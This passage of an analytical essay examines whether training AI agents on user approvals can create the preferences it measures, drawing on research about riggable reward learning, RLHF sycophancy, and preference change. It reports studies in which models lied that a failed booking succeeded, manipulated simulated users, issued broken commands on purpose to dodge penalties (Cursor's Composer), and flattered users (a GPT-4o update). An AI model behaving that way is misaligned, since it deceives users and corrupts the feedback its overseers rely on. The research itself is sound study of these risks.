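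An agent's conclusions about a user can also depend on the underlying model. When the two kinds of evidence pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The experiment can't show which model was right, because it measured success by what people later chose. Someone who writes "avoid risky bets" and then keeps taking them may have described themselves badly, or may want an agent because they don't trust their own choices.

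The result supports learning from comparisons, but it doesn't apply to approvals. Participants saw both lotteries every time, and the researchers selected the pairs to be informative. An agent's user typically sees one hotel, which the agent selected because it expected the user to accept it.

### Whose ranking is in the log?

The agent's part in selecting the option creates a problem that closer attention and better wording don't solve. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, analyse what someone can infer from an AI's recommendations alone. In their model, an AI has a fixed ranking of all options but may misunderstand the list it has to choose from. For a list $S$, it recommends

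$$c(S) = \text{the highest-ranked option in } I(S)$$

where $I(S)$ is the list as the AI interprets it. The interpretation may leave out some options or add others. Kops and Tsakas require only that it respects inclusion, which means that if every hotel on list $S$ is also on list $T$, everything in $I(S)$ must also be in $I(T)$.

This is enough to infer how the AI ranks some options. If it recommends the business hotel from a short list, it must also consider that hotel when choosing from any longer list that includes the short one. If it then recommends the quiet hotel from the longer list, it must rank the quiet hotel above the business hotel.

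Other parts of the ranking can stay hidden. Suppose there are three hotels, one quiet, one for business travellers and one above the market square. The agent recommends the quiet hotel whenever it is on the list and the business hotel otherwise, even when the user asks only about the market square. An observer can tell that the agent ranks the quiet hotel above the business one, but not why it never recommends the market-square hotel. The agent could rank that hotel last, or it could never recognize it as an option, in which case it could even rank it first. Kops and Tsakas point out that an AI's recommendations can all agree with a user's preferences even when its underlying ranking doesn't.

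They prove that recommendations identify the whole ranking if the interpretation meets a stricter condition, which they call double monotonicity. One interpreted list may then contain another only if the original lists were related in the same way:

$$I(S) \subseteq I(T) \iff S \subseteq T$$

Under this condition, the AI never overlooks an option or treats two as the same. Its only possible mistake is to confuse options consistently, for example by always mistaking the quiet hotel for the business one and vice versa. An observer could then recover the ranking of ten hotels from 55 recommendations, one for each hotel alone and one for each pair. The model assumes that the same list always gets the same answer, but real agents may recommend different hotels on different days.

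The 55 recommendations would reveal the agent's ranking, not the user's. Checking whether the two match would require separate evidence of what the user prefers. Approvals could provide some of it if the user compared each proposal with the hotels the agent had passed over. But if the user approves nearly everything unread, the approvals add almost nothing to the agent's decisions, and the log mostly records the agent's ranking as if it were the user's.

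## Can training on approvals produce the preferences it then measures?

If a log of approvals mostly records an agent's own ranking, training the agent on that log could change users' preferences as well as repeat the agent's mistakes. Users who keep approving quiet hotels may come to like them, and their later approvals would then seem to confirm that the agent had been right from the start. This feedback loop requires that people's tastes move toward the agent's choices and that the developer then train the agent on those people's responses.

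Training on approvals can also go wrong when people's tastes stay the same, because the system gets better at producing whatever they already reward, including flattery. Approval rises whether the system changes people's tastes or only caters to them, so the two are easy to confuse.

### The loop step by step

Suppose a user's taste for quiet hotels is a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the agent's estimate of it is $e$. The agent books a hotel that matches its estimate. The user's taste moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward that hotel. The agent then sees how the user responded and moves its estimate a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the user's taste:

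$$u' = u + \alpha(e - u), \qquad e' = e + \beta(u - e)$$

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the user prefers central hotels, with $u = 0.2$, but the agent starts at $e = 0.8$, perhaps because most of its other users like quiet. The table tracks both values for $\alpha = 0.1$ and two learning rates for the agent. Agreement is 100% minus the gap between $u$ and $e$.

| Round | User and agent, $\beta = 0.3$ | Agreement | User and agent, $\beta = 0.02$ | Agreement |
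|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 and 0.80 | 40% | 0.20 and 0.80 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.26 and 0.62 | 64% | 0.26 and 0.79 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.32 and 0.45 | 87% | 0.36 and 0.77 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.35 and 0.35 | over 99% | 0.56 and 0.73 | 83% |
| 40 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 100% | 0.70 and 0.70 | over 99% |

In each round the user closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap and the agent closes a fraction $\beta$, so by the end the user has covered

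$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

of the original gap. That is a quarter with the faster agent and 83% with the slower one. Recorded agreement rises to complete in both cases. A developer who saw only the agreement would conclude that both agents had learned what the user likes, although the slower one mostly taught the user to like what it booked.

How fast the agent learns depends partly on how much the user's responses reveal. A user who approves hotels without looking gives the agent little reason to change its estimate, which amounts to a low $\beta$. If the user approves everything, $\beta$ is zero, and the agent stays at 0.8 while the user's taste moves all the way there. (An inattentive user may also have a lower $\alpha$, since a hotel they barely looked at can't do much to their taste before they arrive.)

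If $\alpha$ is zero, the loop can't produce preferences. The user stays at 0.2, the agent's estimate falls to match, and agreement again becomes complete, this time because the estimate is correct. The experiments in which a computer openly chose people's holiday destinations suggest that $\alpha$ may be zero when people know they didn't choose, but those experiments were small. Agreement alone can't show whether $\alpha$ is zero, because it becomes complete either way.

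It also matters whether the AI changes people's tastes or only their answers. If the hotel user's answers moved a sixth of the way toward the agent's estimate, as ratings did in the experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, but their taste stayed at 0.2, the agent would learn a sixth more slowly and its estimate would still end up at 0.2.

The equations assume that every change in taste lasts. If the user's taste also drifts 5% of the way back toward 0.2 in each round, then with the slower agent it rises to about 0.53 after 20 rounds and slowly falls. Eventually both numbers return to 0.2, because the drift keeps pulling the user's taste away from any other value on which the two agree. But the user is still at about 0.41 after 100 rounds, and 100 hotel bookings is a lot for most people. So how long a shift lasts matters as much as how large it is. In the choice blindness experiments, for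 example, the shift in political attitudes seemed to outlast the shift in ratings of faces.

### When an agent can steer what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, precisely define this kind of problem. They consider an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, which scores every possible history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that uses a history to assign each candidate reward function a probability of being the right one.

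The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't alter. The agent's history then merely helps it find out what those facts are. The process is *riggable* if the agent can change, by how it acts, which reward function it will learn on average. Formally, take the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar{R}(h)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $h$ is a complete history, and $\bar{R}(h)$ is the average of the possible reward functions after that history, weighted by their probabilities. If the sum is the same for every policy, the process is unriggable. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still be influenceable.

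In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Success is easier for a banker, so becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1.

- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Whom the child asks may change the answer, but the child can't predict in which direction.
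- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

An agent that maximises reward behaves strangely under a riggable process. If asking the mother loses the agent one point whichever career is right, it still asks her, because it would end up with 9 points rather than the 1 it would get after asking the father. In a small simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent knew that both parents would say doctor, but its rules treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. So it went straight for the banker's money without asking either parent. That was worth 4.9 points by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the reward function it would have learned by asking.

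When an agent learns a user's taste in hotels, whether the process is riggable again depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, bookings can reveal the user's taste but not change it. If it is above zero, the agent's bookings predictably affect the taste it will later learn, so the process is riggable. Suppose quiet hotels are easier to find, so that a user who likes them is easier to satisfy. An agent that planned far enough ahead to maximise approvals would then have a reason to book quiet hotels until the user liked them.

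The agent in the two equations doesn't plan ahead. It books what it thinks the user wants and shifts their taste by accident. A riggable process lets an agent rig it, but whether training leads real systems to do so is an empirical question. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so riggable processes would be hard to avoid altogether.

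### Learning to please people as they are

The clearest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with a user's view even when it is false or unwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight preference for agreement among the people who rate replies can become a strong tendency to agree in the trained model. The analysis assumes that the raters' preferences do not change.

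Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives the agreeing reply a score about 0.2 higher. In the idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of a reply $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is its score and $k$ is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If the model agreed with the false belief in 30% of its replies before training, it will agree in about 54% with $k = 5$ and 76% with $k = 10$. (This assumes, for simplicity, that all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another.) The raters were almost evenly split, but the model ends up agreeing most of the time.

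To test how often real reward models have such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies increased sycophancy on those questions and decreased it on the others. So optimising for human approval makes models more honest on most questions of this type, but less honest on a large minority.

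Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the tilt is worse when the person who wrote the request rates the reply, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour a reply that shares it. They don't test this. If they are right, the tilt would be worse in approvals of agents' choices, since the person who approves a choice is nearly always the one who made the request.

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy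 in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The company had earlier said that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). That criticism assumes that users' immediate reactions differed from what they would want in the long run, but it doesn't imply that the model had changed what they wanted. A few days would also have been a short time for such a change.

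Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown in a simulation that such training can teach a model to deceive and manipulate users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on ratings from users played by other AI models. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

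In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves and behaved well with the rest. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other AI models to filter the data, but these had limited effects and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The results show that training can find whatever behaviour a rating system rewards, even when very few people reward it. They don't show how real people would respond, because the researchers wrote the rules the simulated users followed when giving ratings. An agent can also earn approval without changing anyone's taste, for example by lying about a booking, though the user will discover the lie on arrival.

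### Training on accepted code

Coding tools are a convenient place to train on approvals because programmers accept or reject AI suggestions all day. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. It now also measures how many accepted characters are still in the code later. Other metrics need care too. An early version of its reinforcement learning rewarded longer completions too much, and the model padded its code with comments.

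Cursor, which makes a competing tool, ties training more closely to users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of its coding agent, Composer, collects users' responses, turns them into rewards and retrains the model, all in about five hours. In a test with real users, the measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

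Training also exposed two loopholes in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model began deliberately issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward each time. In both cases, the model influenced which of its actions were used as evidence about it. The agent in Armstrong and colleagues' simulation, which avoided asking its parents, had a similar incentive.

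Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool with such tricks, because they have work to finish and will notice when it isn't done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But users may have come to want something only after using the model, so a model could also score higher because programmers had grown used to its style.

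Checking whether code is still there a day later removes many careless acceptances, but it can't distinguish programmers who kept the code because it was good from those who have come to think that good code looks like Composer's. Neither GitHub nor Cursor reports measuring programmers' preferences before they used the tool, so their results are evidence that training on acceptances changes models, but not that it changes programmers' preferences.

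### Approved at first, regretted later

The best evidence on how approval compares with later regret comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?* They studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using AI models to classify them so that researchers didn't have to read them. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. They call this the potential for disempowerment, and they recorded it separately from "actualized" disempowerment, in which the conversation contained signs that the harm had occurred.

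Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, the most common kind of severe potential. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values.

Some people in the smaller group had Claude draft messages, which they sent to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Afterwards they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had approved Claude's words by sending them, but later disowned them instead of adopting them as their own. A system trained on whether they sent the messages would have counted each one as a success.

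Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those in which people had come to believe something false. Conversations in which people had acted or made judgements against their own values received a much smaller share.

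This last difference is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. Even so, developers could detect the problem from the ratings of people who realised that the AI's words weren't theirs, whereas people who accepted a false belief as their own gave good ratings. Feedback of this kind is therefore least likely to reveal a problem when people have most fully adopted what the AI said.

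Sharma and colleagues don't show that Claude created the preferences it satisfied. Users mostly sought the validation they got, and they had often formed the belief before the conversation. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. Sharma and colleagues also looked for regret only within the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message the next week and never told Claude.

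The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025. People may have come to want this kind of help, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, different people may have started leaving ratings, or new models may have behaved differently. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

They also tested one link between ratings and training. For each of 360 artificial requests designed to elicit disempowering replies, they had a Claude model write up to 32 replies and kept the one that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The requests were unrealistic and the AI grader was inconsistent, but the result is a useful check on the thumbs-up figures, because developers can combine users' ratings with other signals and the resulting reward model needn't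 share the users' bias.

### Do people move as well?

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes much closer to the loop in the equations. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

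The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched toward sad, its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them sad, it called every group sad, because the pictures didn't help predict the answers and sad was always the better guess. An agent that has to pick one hotel could exaggerate a preference in the same way. If people give most approvals regardless of the hotel but approve quiet hotels slightly more often, the agent may book a quiet hotel every time.

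In the next stage, a new group of 50 people judged each set of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. In the answers they gave before seeing the network's, they called 49.9% of the sets more sad at the start and 61.4% in the last of six blocks, about three quarters of the way to the network's 65%. People who saw other people's answers didn't become reliably more biased.

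Part of the effect came from the label. When people believed the network's answers came from a person, their figure reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they believed human answers came from an AI, it reached 54.6%, although the same answers labeled as human had no reliable effect.

In a later experiment, people looked at AI-generated portraits of financial managers, 85% of them white men. They then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. People who looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

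This is good evidence that people's independent judgements can move toward an AI system's, at least for a while. It is compatible with the holiday experiments, because the computer there chose at random, whereas these people had been told that the AI was trained to do the task, so they had a reason to learn from it. In a separate task, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, so willingness to learn from an AI can also help people.

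The experiments still didn't test the loop that would matter for approvals. Participants judged whether faces were sad, which has a correct answer, unlike a preference for quiet hotels. The people whose judgements moved hadn't supplied the training data, and Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the new answers or test whether the bias lasted. In terms of the equations, they showed that $\alpha$ can be well above zero for a judgement while the AI's own bias stays fixed.

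Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated users it had influenced. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. After training, the model left out the drawbacks and persuaded many more users to try it. This is steering in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the model changed what users did before they gave their ratings. Williams and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, and the better ratings came from a rule they had written.

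A model that starts by pleasing people might end up changing their preferences, if being flattered makes them want more flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair their conflicts with others and increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. But people may prefer a flattering AI simply because they have always enjoyed flattery and the AI reliably provides it.

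The evidence strongly supports the loop in which models learn to please people whose tastes stay fixed. There is also evidence for the separate steps of the loop in which training changes the tastes it then measures. People's judgements can shift toward an AI's, and companies do train systems on users' responses within hours. But none of these studies follows real people's preferences through the whole loop.

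An experiment could do so by varying the agent's starting estimate of a user's tastes. Researchers could randomly give some new users an agent that assumes they love quiet hotels and others an agent that assumes they love central ones. Both agents would learn from their users' responses for several months. All the users would then choose hotels without the agent, on a different site. If $\alpha$ is zero, the two groups should end up with the same tastes on average, however wrong the agents were at first. If it isn't, the model predicts a lasting difference equal to $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ times the difference between the agents' starting estimates. With starting estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, the lasting difference would be 0.15 for the faster agent in the table and 0.5 for the slower one.

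The researchers would also need groups who received the same bookings without being asked to approve them, to separate the effect of approving from the effect of a good stay. Even then, the experiment would measure only how far tastes had moved. It would not determine whether the agent should serve the old tastes or the new ones.

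## How could an agent learn preferences it did not help to create?

Suppose someone preferred central hotels, but now prefers quiet ones after an agent spent a year booking them. The agent could follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. So far this is an ordinary problem of self-control. But suppose training has taught the assistant to soothe people's worries about their health, because this satisfies them more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice stops worrying and ends up content with both her diet and her assistant, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first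 request.

### Adapting and endorsing

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. If satisfying desires is all that matters, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm, since it doesn't want them. Elster thought this was a poor defence of keeping the grapes from the fox, since it thinks they are sour only because it can't have them.

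A user who only ever sees quiet hotels could lose interest in central ones in the same way, and would then say in a survey that they were content. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their desires, as someone on a small budget might set out to enjoy the suburbs. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that character planning leaves people with coherent preferences, unlike sour grapes. An agent could look for preferences that don't fit together. If a user no longer likes central hotels but still loves museums, late bars and walking home from dinner, they may dislike central hotels only because they stopped seeing any.

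Elster's idea covers only part of the problem. The agent doesn't make central hotels unavailable, and a user can grow to like quiet hotels without starting to dislike anything else.

In 1971, another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, drew attention to what people want to want. An addict may crave a drug and wish they didn't, but a user who likes quiet hotels may be happy to have that preference. If this kind of endorsement makes a desire someone's own, it hardly matters that an agent started it. This view is appealing because nobody chooses their first tastes.

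But whatever changes a desire can also change whether the person endorses it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Which desire Bob endorses depends on when he is asked. Beforehand, he wants never to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, but afterwards he wants always to see them, even if he were to stop believing.

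Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, and propose limits on how they do it. One is that people should endorse what happened when they look back on it, which the converted Bob would do. Another limits the influence itself:

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the system's behaviour and $\pi_0$ for some baseline. The formula caps the distance between the preferences expected under each. With a cap of 0.1, if someone's taste for quiet would otherwise be 0.2, an agent couldn't raise it above 0.3. Kanwal and Tran call this a limit on speed, but as written it limits the size of the change. They also add up the gaps over time and cap the total. This total counts a lasting change again at every step,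 so even a tiny one eventually reaches the cap.

Those details are fixable, but choosing the baseline is harder. Without the agent, the user would probably have used a booking site, which also ranks hotels and may shape what people like.

### As judged by themselves

Governments face a similar question when they use nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. A canteen might list its healthiest dishes first, for example. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". An agent that proposes a single hotel is giving a strong nudge, so it could be held to the same standard, which is whether the user would be glad of the choice if they were thinking clearly and knew the facts.

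In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) discusses whether nudges make people better off by their own judgment. This standard is simple to apply when people already know what they want or need help with self-control. It becomes ambiguous when people would be content with either of two nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preference. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap, basic health plan. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. If she were instead automatically enrolled in a more expensive, comprehensive plan, she would prefer that one.

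The economist Robert Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no unique answer for experiences that transform a person, since people might be happy either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. A hotel booking rarely transforms anyone, but Mary's case shows that a default can create the same difficulty without a transformation.

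Even asking people both before and after a choice can go wrong, as Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Nudging for changing selves*. In one example, someone deciding whether to adopt a child values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value those lives at only 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the test, but it would take them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12.

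Pettigrew's answer is to average how much a person values each life at different times. If the person gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self, life as a parent scores

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99$$

and life without children scores 120, so the nudge fails.

Suppose our hotel user now rates central hotels 8 and quiet ones 6, and a year of quiet hotels would change these ratings to 5 and 9. With the same weights, the quiet year scores 6.75. A year of central hotels would not change their ratings and would score 8. The quiet year scores higher only if the later self gets more than two thirds of the weight.

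Averaging too readily favours changes that make people very enthusiastic. Pettigrew also describes someone who values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. At first he says a nudge towards adopting seems illegitimate, but it passes under his method, with parenthood scoring 38 and childlessness 12. It would pass even if the later self had only a little over a thirtieth of the weight. The same arithmetic would justify almost any booking by an agent that could make its users adore the result. Pettigrew lets people give little weight to a future self they don't recognise, but few people have decided in advance how much weight to give their future taste in hotels.

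### A reward that the agent can change

Carroll and colleagues express the problem in the mathematics that researchers use to train AI systems. Normally, a system in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, reaches a new state, and receives a reward from a fixed formula. Carroll and colleagues make the reward depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change it:

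$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Someone has to decide which $\theta$ should score each action. Using the person's state at the time gives the system a reason to convert Bob, even though it seems like the natural choice. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob hates it, and each later one scores +100. The total is positive by the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

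Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible cognitive states, this happens whenever the change raises average satisfaction and the system plans far enough ahead. A shorter planning horizon prevents some manipulation but can encourage other kinds. Clickbait, for example, scores well when a system plans only for the next click, because the loss of trust comes later.

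They compare eight ways of scoring a system, and all of them have serious weaknesses.

| Preferences that score the system | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | Converting Bob pays off |
| The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any change they end up liking counts as a success |
| The person's at the start | Changing them seems to bring no reward | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
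| Those they would have had without the system | It allows for natural growth | It gives up on helping people improve on that |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | It rules out manipulation | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system can't plan to exploit a change | It still rewards clickbait |
| One set that someone has declared correct | It works if they are right | Somebody has to decide |
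| All those the person could come to have | No version of the person loses out | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Scoring an agent by a person's starting preferences doesn't prevent it from influencing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that served only this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to hate it.

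The rule in the last row of the table requires every version of the person to find the system at least as good as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that an agent following this rule would often do nothing. That is true in Bob's case, but it needn't be true when an agent books hotels. If the agent books the hotel the user would have found anyway and saves them forty minutes, the user is better off whether they prefer quiet hotels or central ones. The rule becomes restrictive when the agent could try something new.

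Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can limit an agent to actions that are unambiguously good, which often means it does nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. They can't derive that decision from the mathematics, because the numbers in the conspiracy theory example would be the same for a man who learns to love opera.

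### Tastes that come from other people

People get many of their tastes from other people's choices. Parents decide what is for dinner, friends pick the film, and a spouse books a walking holiday for someone who has always gone to the beach. Many people are grateful for this, and some seek it out. They may ask an agent to surprise them, and keeping to their earlier tastes would then defeat the purpose. Some of this shaping is deliberate. Kanwal and Tran point out that theorists of democracy think institutions have a central duty to develop values such as fairness and tolerance.

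Holding people to their earlier preferences has a cost too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose circumstances keep changing, so that different values come to suit them. Each person adapts to the new circumstances, but their AI assistant pulls them back towards its out-of-date picture of them. If we leave out social influence and random exploration, their equations imply that the person lags behind their circumstances by

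$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

times as much as they would without the assistant. Here $\alpha$ is the assistant's pull on the person and $\beta$ is how fast it learns, as in the earlier loop model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the lag is a third longer for an assistant with $\beta = 0.3$ and six times as long for one with $\beta = 0.02$. Someone who now travels with small children and needs to be near a park could go on thinking of themselves as a person who likes remote hotels. These results follow from the assumption that assistants have such a pull, for which the model provides no evidence.

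Unlike an agent, a friend who chooses a film usually has to sit through it too. A person's friends have different tastes, but millions of people may share one agent that recommends the same kind of hotel to them all. The agent's developer may earn a commission. The agent can also record every reaction and use it to choose for the next person, which friends don't usually do.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that help people over long periods. Preferences change, depend on the situation and the people around us, and come from deeper values and reasons. Aiming for what a person would want if they were better informed doesn't always work, because people's values sometimes change without their learning anything. The paper proposes that assistants instead meet the standards of a good assistant.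 Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, doesn't pretend that hard choices are easy, and leaves room for the person's values to grow without manipulating the person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can learn simple scores for narrow tasks such as travel planning, so they wouldn't object to a hotel agent learning that someone wants to pay under £100. They worry about an assistant that helps run someone's life for years. Their proposal has an advantage for such an assistant, because people who have never used it can judge whether it behaves well, and it can't have shaped their judgement. But they also say that even a good assistant has to learn each user's preferences. It would therefore still need evidence of those preferences that it didn't produce itself.

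*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values and avoid preventing legitimate ones. The two kinds of change are often hard to tell apart. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become less thorough. Either explanation could also apply to a traveller who once weighed noise, price and location and now looks only at price.

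For hotels, it seems reasonable to book according to the user's current taste, unless they have asked for something else, but not to treat a change in that taste as proof that earlier bookings were right. Someone who now likes quiet hotels would find it odd if their agent kept booking central ones because they preferred those last year. But if the developer scores last year's bookings by this year's taste, the agent gets credit for having changed that taste, so the developer needs a record of what users wanted before the agent chose for them. This doesn't resolve Alice's case, because she explicitly asked the assistant to ignore what she would say later.

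### Getting evidence the agent didn't produce

The simplest way to get such a record is to ask before the agent proposes anything. Comparisons are probably better than an open question, since in *Should I State or Should I Show?* an agent learned about as much from two difficult choices between lotteries as from written instructions. A new user could choose between a few pairs of hotels, with one hotel in each pair quieter and the other better located. This takes time, and people may have no view about hotels in a country they have never visited, and may form one while answering. The agent chose the questions, so even this record isn't entirely independent of it.

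Showing the user three hotels instead of one lets the developer learn which ones the user turns down. But the agent still draws up the list, and it could put its favourite beside two poor hotels. The order of the list could also affect the choice. In a study that Pettigrew describes, people were more likely to choose the first of two products shown in quick succession. The agent could shuffle the list, highlight nothing and include a hotel it doesn't expect the user to like. That would give the developer better evidence, but the user would have more to read. It might also change the user's taste more, because Hornsby and Love's model predicts no change from approving a lone hotel but some change from choosing among several.

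Developers can also record whether the user or the agent made each choice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated selections may reflect an existing preference, the effect of what people saw earlier, or both. Suppose a log contains 20 quiet hotels, of which the agent proposed 18 and the user found two. Only those two are the user's own choices, and if they came last, the other 18 may have influenced them. So the log should also include dates, the other hotels on the screen and whether the user opened the agent's message. This takes little effort, although it means storing more about people's behaviour. The record could remind users who made each choice, but it would not change the agent's influence on their taste.

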